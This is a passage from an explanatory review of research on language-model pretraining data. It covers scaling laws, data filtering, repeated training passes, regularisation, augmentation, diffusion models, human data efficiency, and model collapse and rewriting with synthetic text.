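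Reasoning seems to depend on the training data in a different way. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million of their pretraining documents. It estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Retraining the models without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so the study used influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a document.

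The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never did. A document that helped with one problem about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope problems, and the most influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or in code. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to cover every case if they have good demonstrations of many procedures. However, the researchers tested only three kinds of school mathematics and saw procedures carry over only between problems of the same kind.

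If this holds more widely, broad data helps with facts and skills in different ways. A model can learn a village's population only from a page that states or implies it, but a few thousand worked examples might teach it to solve equations that nobody has written down.

### Does code teach reasoning?

Computer code is the standard example of data that might help with tasks outside its own subject. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual explanations: code is logically consistent, builds large structures from small parts, and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. Ruis and colleagues found that code was heavily over-represented among the documents that most influenced mathematical answers, but this was true of the documents that made answers worse as well as those that improved them.

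Changing the share of code in pretraining gives mixed results. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In models with a billion parameters, more code was strongly correlated with lower scores on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (−0.94 and −0.77). It was also correlated with higher scores on some tests of social and other reasoning, but only at 0.24 to 0.51, and with nine mixtures any correlation below about 0.67 could easily be chance. The lower physical reasoning scores may not be due to code itself. When the total number of tokens is fixed, more code means less of something else, and the models may have done worse because they saw fewer stories and instructions about physical objects. The effects also changed with model size, so they may not apply to larger models.

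Other data also helps with code only selectively, which weakens the case for variety for its own sake. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) kept 70% of the pretraining data the same and varied the remaining 30%. Including a task's own examples in the mixture made a detectable difference on only 14 of 27 tasks, and the kinds of task that models learned most readily were not the ones that helped most with writing code. The paper recommends keeping closely related data dominant and adding other material in limited amounts.

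### The long-tail account of scaling

The rarity of most concepts may also explain why extra data helps less and less. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues propose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model has either learned or not. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a few skills are useful constantly and most hardly ever, so that the k-th most common one is needed with probability

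p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If a model has learned the n most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones, and adding those up gives something proportional to n^−α. Suppose that learning a skill takes τ examples. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k that use skill k, so the rarest skill that the model can learn is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Solving for n gives

n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), and so avoidable loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

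which has the same form as the data penalty in the scaling law.

Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. From a trillion tokens, it can learn whatever comes up at least once per billion tokens. Another nine trillion tokens of the same mixture add only the skills that come up between once per billion and once per ten billion, and nearly all of the new text covers things the model could already do. A collection aimed at one missing skill might supply the 1,000 examples with far less text. If this account is right, it is the best argument for breadth over volume. It also implies, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, that repeating old text cannot help much with rare skills, because repetition adds no new examples of them.

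Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed this rule. Networks learned the subtasks roughly from the most common to the rarest. They learned each one quite suddenly, but these steps averaged out into a smooth curve. In real language models, however, the loss on most tokens falls gradually over several model sizes, so Michaud and colleagues suppose that most predictions draw on many skills at once.

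The account also predicts that the exponent for model size is α and the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. With the refitted constants given earlier, α would be 0.348 and the data exponent should be 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of error, in that the account usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training continues.

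A smooth scaling curve is not evidence of a long tail. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. No point or link in such a network is much rarer than the others, yet the loss still followed a power law. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which more data lets a model use words further back, gives data exponents of 0.185 for simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, although it includes no list of skills.

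Another objection comes from *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which attributes most of the improvement in larger models to better prediction of frequent words. This objection seems weaker, because predicting a common word can take a rare skill, such as following a mathematical proof well enough to tell that the next word is "not".

The long-tail account is therefore a plausible description of what models learn late, and it agrees with the counts of concepts and references above. But there are other credible explanations for the scaling law.

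### When does strict filtering win?

Developers usually narrow their data by discarding most of the web, and at modest budgets they have good reason to. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites efficiency gains of six to nine times from curation, filtering and synthetic text, and recommends that open projects devote at least 80% of their compute to data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) argues for a small, dense corpus in German, using models with 350 million parameters and a budget of 100 billion tokens. That budget allows either training on varied web text or making about 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of concentrated educational text.

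That budget is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and strict selection may stop working not far above it. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the highest-quality tier of a corpus began to get worse beyond about 10²¹ operations, having used up the good text. Adding the lower tiers, labeled by quality, helped at every budget, and more at larger ones.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the most extreme test in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of various sizes on the raw text and on each filtered set, making many passes where necessary. A model with 15 million parameters never looked likely to do better on the raw text than on most of the filtered sets. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better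 on the raw text than on any of the filtered sets. The tests used clean text, including educational web pages, which should have favoured the filters.

Mohri and colleagues then added documents with the words in random order, and with enough training most of these mixtures improved the 330-million-parameter model. They explain that a scrambled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris", which is enough to suggest a connection. They expect false statements to do more harm than noise. But when they searched the crawl for pages relevant to a sample of exam questions, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

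This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on raw text would overtake training on text passed through a moderately strict filter at around 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times less. The projection also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. The best filter gets looser as models get larger and train for longer, and this trend seems more reliable than the 10³⁰ figure.

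### Separating breadth from volume

The raw sample was nearly fifty times larger than the most strictly filtered one, so volume alone, rather than breadth, could explain its success.

An experiment in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, though only in models with 80 million active parameters. When every model got the same number of distinct tokens, filtered text worked better than raw text. But filtering leaves less text, and when the experiment accounted for this by repeating the filtered text 32 times, raw text worked better. This suggests that the discarded text was worse per token but helped because there was so much of it. Jha and colleagues think a less strict filter would probably beat both.

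Many of the better-known results don't isolate the effect of variety in this way. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* scored 24 points higher than its predecessor on the exam-style benchmark MMLU after Ai2 added more varied sources and filtered the web pages more precisely. Either change could explain most of the gain. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that scaling to 100 billion captioned images helped most with less-covered cultures and languages, but a bigger crawl increases both the number of images and how much of the world they cover.

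The number of sources is not a reliable measure of how varied the data is. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples of an AI agent at work, with tasks from the best 4, 8 or 16 sources, and the number of sources made almost no difference. Yet an earlier version of the dataset had been limited by a shortage of different task descriptions. If the sources contain similar tasks, using 16 may add no more variety than using 4.

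*No Filter* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison between two models, each trained on a billion image-text pairs. One set of pairs was restricted to English, and the other was drawn from the whole world.

| Test | English pairs | Worldwide pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition | 66.96% | 66.32% |
| COCO, matching pictures to captions | 56.72% | 52.80% |
| Dollar Street, household objects from homes around the world | 46.05% | 48.28% |
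| GLDv2, landmarks | 28.21% | 30.67% |

The models were trained on the same amount of data, so breadth rather than volume can explain why each was better at different things. Breadth determined which places and objects a model had a chance to learn about. Broader data also lowered scores on the standard tests, ImageNet and COCO, because every picture from elsewhere replaced one that would have helped with them. A developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the broader data were worse.

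## How far can a fixed stock of data be stretched?

The estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens assumes that developers will train on the same text several times. Researchers have since measured more exactly how much this repetition helps and have found ways to make it help more, mostly by using extra compute.

### Why a second pass teaches less

At each position, training raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p is 0.2 on the first pass through a text and 0.5 on the second, 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the model learns less from the second pass.

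Repeated passes over the same data also change what a model learns from it. A web page about a bridge contains grammar and facts that appear on thousands of other pages, along with a misspelt name and a phone number that appear nowhere else. Only the grammar and facts help the model with new text. After many passes, more of the improvement comes from memorising details like the name and phone number. Eventually the loss on unseen text starts to rise while the loss on the training text keeps falling, a failure known as overfitting.

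### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for hundreds of passes. They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. The repeats of U distinct tokens are then worth

U × [(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

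where R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Adding up the series and approximating the powers with an exponential gives

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* = (1 − δ)/δ

D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much. The fitted value of R* is about 15.4, which makes each pass worth roughly 94% of the one before. For a trillion distinct tokens:

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
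|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 |

The first three repeats of a dataset add a lot of value for the compute they use, but later repeats add much less. For a dataset of one trillion tokens, going from 16 passes to 40 means processing another 24 trillion tokens for the value of 4.6 trillion new ones.

D′ takes the place of D in the scaling law, so repeats lower the floor under the loss without removing it. In the earlier example with 15 trillion tokens, the data penalty was 0.0316. Four passes would cut it to about 0.0195, and no number of passes could bring it below 0.0114. (This combines constants from two separate fits, so it is only a rough guide.)

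Experiments directly support the claim about four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion distinct tokens. In somewhat smaller models, scores on 19 language tasks hardly changed up to about four passes. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code didn't lower those scores either, so Muennighoff and colleagues suggest doubling the data by adding code and then repeating the mixture four times.

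One clear flaw in the formula is that D′ never falls, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw runs in which further passes over the data made the model worse. They left most of these runs out of the fit.

### When repeats do harm

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained each model on both fresh and repeated text and calculated the value of the repeats directly from the measured losses, without first fitting a formula. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, the drop to half value would take about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the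 same text.

Their main result is a rule for the cost of repeating text instead of using new text:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = extra passes ÷ distinct tokens per parameter

Loss is measured in bits per byte of text. With five distinct tokens per parameter and four passes, z is 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.01, which agrees with the finding that four passes add very little loss. If the model grows but the text doesn't, there are fewer tokens per parameter, so z rises. On a billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after about four. A developer with a fixed stock of text can therefore repeat it fewer times as its models grow.

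Developers usually repeat only part of their data, which does less harm than repeating all of it. Drawing half of the training tokens from a subset seen twice raised the loss by at most 0.004, and seeing the subset eight times raised it by 0.02 to 0.03. Repeating each portion many times in a row, rather than returning to it once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46. Code tolerated less repetition than prose, presumably because it is more predictable. A model trained on GitHub code began to get worse well before 16 passes, while one trained on books had not begun to get worse by then.

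All of these models were small, and Chai and Xiong trained them without any of the usual protections against overfitting, which make a large difference.

### Stronger regularisation and several models at once

Regularisation is anything in training that discourages memorising. Weight decay, the usual form, lets a parameter stay large only if many examples keep pushing it up. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, a value copied from GPT-3.

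In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay about 30 times stronger, larger models kept doing better, even at 140 times the size implied by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

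Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, gave a further gain. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Earlier theoretical work offers an explanation: when any one of several clues is enough to make a prediction, a single model tends to learn only one, and separately trained models learn different ones.

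The best loss with ordinary training was 3.75. The estimated limit was 3.43 for a single model as its size grows indefinitely, and 3.17 for an ensemble as both the number of models and their size grow indefinitely. The paper's headline figure, a 5.17-fold saving in data, is for the ensemble limit, which nobody can reach. The researchers did train an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which gave a 3.75-fold saving in data.

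Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. But when Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and the output of eight such models, it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. *q0* (2026) reduces the compute needed for training by building the ensemble from snapshots of a single run, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that rewriting the text with a model adds to the gain from ensembles.

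Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving, 17.5-fold, from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens together scored 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. This comparison favors the method because the 73-billion-token run used its original settings. With 4 billion tokens, updating the model after smaller batches of text had alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

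### Changing the text between passes

Another way to discourage memorising is to alter the text a little each time, which researchers call augmentation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* makes a second copy of each passage, x̃, with random tokens hidden, and trains the model to predict the next token in both:

L = L(x) + λL(x̃)

Here λ sets how much the damaged copy counts. The paper's baseline already used strong weight decay, so any gain is in addition to the benefit of weight decay. On 100 million tokens, the loss fell by 0.030 (from 3.347 to 3.317) at 1.4 billion parameters, but by only 0.006 at 72 million. Larger models probably benefit more because they have more room to memorise.

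In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several augmentations on a model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, the model reached its lowest loss, 4.015, after 16 passes through the data, then got steadily worse. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the loss to 3.841. Reversing half of the passages also helped, as did sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one. Combining all three lowered the loss to 3.805. Rearranging passages so that the model had to fill in the middle helped much less, and the model overfitted as early as it did without augmentation.

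Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual setting, so some of their gain might disappear in a comparison with a better-regularised baseline.

Augmentation can also hurt when the data is repeated only a few times. Chai and Xiong varied how the same text was split into tokens, which lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 passes over the data but raised it slightly at four or fewer.

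### Diffusion language models

Some models have this variation built into their training. A diffusion language model trains on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Depending on which tokens are hidden, a passage of L tokens can produce up to 2^L different versions, so repeats are rarely identical. An ordinary model gets the same L prediction tasks from that passage on every pass.

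Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million tokens. They fitted the repetition formula to the diffusion models and got an R* of about 500 instead of 15. With that value, a trillion tokens seen 40 times would count as 38.5 trillion unique tokens, but the fit used datasets at least 10,000 times smaller than a trillion tokens.

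In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well on 500 million distinct tokens as an ordinary one did on 1.5 billion. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 10 billion tokens of Python, repeating the data about 150 times. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one and roughly matched leading ordinary code models trained on trillions of distinct tokens.

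Diffusion models are a poor choice when fresh text is plentiful. Earlier studies found that they needed up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss in a single pass over the data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models do best with two to five times as much data as ordinary models for the same compute budget. It also projects that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse. Testing this would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which the largest developers could afford.

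Diffusion itself may not be essential, though, because its advantage over a well-regularised ordinary model looks small. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison at 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a much lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which is about level because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces the benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens and finds that ordinary models with suitable regularisation can do as well or better. Ni and colleagues still saw a gap after adding noise to their ordinary models, but they used the usual weight decay.

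### How large were the tests?

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Distinct tokens | Compared with | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | Fresh text | Nearly 4-fold |
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 200 million | Ordinary training with the best number of passes | 2.09-fold |
| The same, with five models (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 billion each | 200 million | Ordinary training with the best number of passes | 3.75-fold |
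| Hidden tokens in a second copy (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*) | 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million | Strong weight decay | About 1.3-fold, from a fitted formula |
| Combined augmentations (Chen and colleagues) | 150 million | 75 million | Weak weight decay | Loss 4.015 to 3.805 |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 1 billion | 500 million | Ordinary model, usual weight decay | Over 3-fold |

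Multiplying these savings together would be a mistake, because the baselines differ and some of the methods prevent the same overfitting.

Simply repeating data a few times is the only method supported by evidence from models large enough to be useful. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 200 million tokens, one 75,000th of Llama 3's training set. They saw similar data savings up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the savings would continue beyond that. If a fivefold saving held at full scale, it would delay the date when training uses up the stock by about 1.8 years, assuming the old growth rate.

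Kim and colleagues' largest model had 0.14 distinct training tokens per parameter, while developers now often use hundreds or thousands. A model trained on that much text is unlikely to overfit, so stronger regularisation may help it little. These methods should become more useful once developers have far more compute than they can use on new text.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on repeating data. The model passes each token through the same layers more than once, which adds computation but no parameters. In tests at around a billion parameters, two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter matched the loss of ordinary models trained on 160, and used less compute.

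### Why do people need so much less?

People learn from far fewer words than any of these models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference he calls close to a millionfold. But the published training sets described earlier are only about 60,000 to 180,000 times as large as a person's intake. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated a gap of four or five orders of magnitude.

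Kim and colleagues also used 200 million tokens. Even at their estimated limit, a loss of 3.17, the uncertainty in predicting the next token is still equal to that of an even choice among about 24 tokens.

Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it is unclear whether they have become much better at learning from each example. The experiment with recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 fits this view, at least for small models, since changing the text helped far more than changing the model. Patel adds that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria to teach a model a professional skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without that many teachers.

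One possible explanation is that evolution did our pretraining. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network, since it holds about 3 gigabytes while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. More plausibly, evolution found good rules and goals for learning. The point about storage seems right, but a small amount of innate knowledge could still greatly reduce the experience a person needs. For example, an expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight might take little room to encode. Frank lists such prior knowledge among the possible explanations for the data gap between humans and language models.

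Another reply is that children also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting the senses would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But he notes that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent, and that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a child could do without all of them, since a deaf child still watches and handles things. Frank also mentions social interaction, which Patel leaves out. Parents answer questions and respond to what the child has just said, whereas a web page is the same for every reader.

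Earlier learning can make a new skill seem to require less data than it does. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that teenagers who seem to learn to drive in thirty hours are adapting what they have learned over roughly two decades. Patel also counts a teenager's first 16 years as training data, but still finds that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

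Under the scaling law, making models larger can do little to close the gap, even though the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. In a compute-optimal model, the model penalty and the data penalty are about equal, so an infinitely large model, which has no model penalty, could have about twice the data penalty and reach the same loss. With the refitted constants, it would need about seven times less data (Patel gets about ten with the original ones). The reduction may be smaller still, because *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more than the usual formula predicts.

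A better reply is that models cover far more subjects than any one person. A single model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Korean grammar, and much of its training text goes towards that range. Suppose that it covers as much as a thousand specialists know. Together, they would have taken in 200 billion tokens, and Llama 3's training set is still 75 times larger. Breadth could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Models also use data more efficiently after pretraining, when they can learn many new text tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

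Patel doesn't think the inefficiency has to hold back AI companies in common work. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before writing useful code would never get a job, but a developer can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The inefficiency matters more in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. According to Patel, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers look for a more efficient way to learn.

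## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

The methods above get more out of the same human text. A developer can also have a model write more text, as the K2 Team did for a large part of its training set. How well this works depends on the material the model writes from. The worst case is a chain of models in which each learns only from the previous model's output.

### How a rare item disappears

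Suppose two documents out of 1,000 mention a certain village. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning the village. The next model trains only on those, and so on. Averaged over many runs, the number of mentions stays at two, but in any one run it varies by chance and might go 2, 3, 1, 1, 0. Once it reaches zero it stays there, because no later model has any record of the village.

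The chance of a zero in the first round is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, and the risk builds up:

| Documents that mention the item, out of 1,000 | Gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

If the chain goes on long enough, common items disappear too, until every document is about the same thing. An item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the village has a 99.8% chance of disappearing from the text and a 0.2% chance of becoming its only subject.

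*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. A model loses rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The village example leaves out two other sources of error in real models. A network may be unable to represent the true frequencies, and training may not find the best fit.

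Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another. Training on the real articles had brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any real articles, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

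The set-up was harsh because the models wrote using beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so drops unusual text faster than random sampling would. Developers also have no reason to throw away the human text they already have.

### Keeping the human text

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the earlier training data and add model-written text to it. The researchers trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it for training the next model. Loss on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

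A simpler task shows why. Suppose that each model only has to estimate an average, and that sampling a dataset of the original size adds one unit of error (measured as variance). If each dataset replaces the last, the errors add up to n units after n generations. If the datasets accumulate, the i-th one makes up only 1/i of the total, so it moves the average by 1/i of its own error and adds 1/i² units of variance:

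1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After 100 generations, error reaches 100 units if each model's output replaces the earlier training data, but only 1.635 units if the output is added to that data. With more generations, the error from accumulating data approaches a limit of π²/6, or about 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

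Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version in which purely synthetic datasets grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the old data did not come only from having more data.

Their evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the stories had little of the variety that a chain of models might lose. In a test with photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer had details such as glasses.

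*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in human data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The results differ partly because the papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed and tests whether a mixture does worse than human data alone. *Position* (2025), a paper about these definitions, notes that accumulation keeps errors bounded even though the human share of the data falls towards zero.

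The comparison in *Strong Model Collapse* is less useful to a developer who has run out of human text, because the realistic alternative to synthetic text is repeating old text. Still, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models but that others can collapse severely anyway. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied.

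### Where new information comes from

Developers rarely train on whatever a model happens to write. They use three main methods, which draw on different sources of information:

| Method | Example | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | A model writes a textbook chapter on soil chemistry | The data that the writing model trained on |
| Rewriting | A model turns a forum thread into questions and answers | The human document, plus anything the model adds |
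| Keeping outputs that pass a check | A model writes 1,000 programs and a computer keeps those that work | The check |

A strong model can pass knowledge to a weaker one by writing training text from scratch, which researchers call distillation. This is less useful to a developer building the strongest model, who has no better one to learn from. Small models trained this way also often fail on rare knowledge, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

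Testing a model's output can supply information the model lacked. If one program in 1,000 works, finding out which one gives about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). In classical information theory, running a program adds no new information if its outcome follows from its code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that this is the wrong standard for a learner with limited computing power. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, but a player who cannot work it out still learns something from seeing it.

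### How much rewritten text helps

Most of the evidence on pretraining concerns models rewriting existing text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and wrote textbooks from scratch. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

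Textbooks did worse, with a notably higher loss when used alone, and in smaller runs their best share of the training data was often below 5%. Larger models did not consistently produce more useful rewrites. A model with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model, and did worse in the Wikipedia style.

The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which filtering could do with less compute. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic data, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of many successive generations.

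Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, suggest that no single share is best. They add the rewritten share, R, to the scaling law:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The floor E now depends on how closely the mixture resembles the test text, and F is a penalty for repeating a stock of T human tokens. Rewriting also takes compute, about 4 operations per rewritten token for each parameter of the rewriting model. If that model is as large as the model being trained, rewriting 30% of the tokens adds 20% to the training compute. For a broad set of web text, the best share of rewritten tokens rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². For mathematics and code it reached 100%, probably because the rewriting model had trained on better mathematics and code than the experiment's human text contained.

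### Does rewriting get past the data limit?

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports that its method, BeyondWeb, can do better than having more human text. It trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 14 tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
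| 20 billion different tokens of web text | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion tokens, plus continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Using half the text twice lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the shortage in this test was mild. BeyondWeb's gain is six times as large, so most of it must come from something other than making up for missing text. Its format may explain part of the gain. DatologyAI estimates that under 2.7% of web text is conversational, and BeyondWeb turns many pages into questions and answers, which is closer to how people use and test models. Denser text may also help, since plain summaries of web pages scored 46.7%, nearly as much as the 47.1% for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model wrote from scratch.

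An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them from BeyondWeb, scored 63.7%, against 56.6% for a model of the same size trained on ordinary web text. The BeyondWeb model reached 56.6% after only 23 billion tokens. But BeyondWeb started from more carefully selected pages, so better selection explains part of this gain.

A bigger problem for the claim is that the models that rewrite or continue the text have trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so they can add knowledge from outside the supposedly limited stock. The same objection applies to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, which trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewrites of each page by an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the rewrites had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much human text, and the gain levelled off at about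 32 rewrites per page. Inserting explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80.

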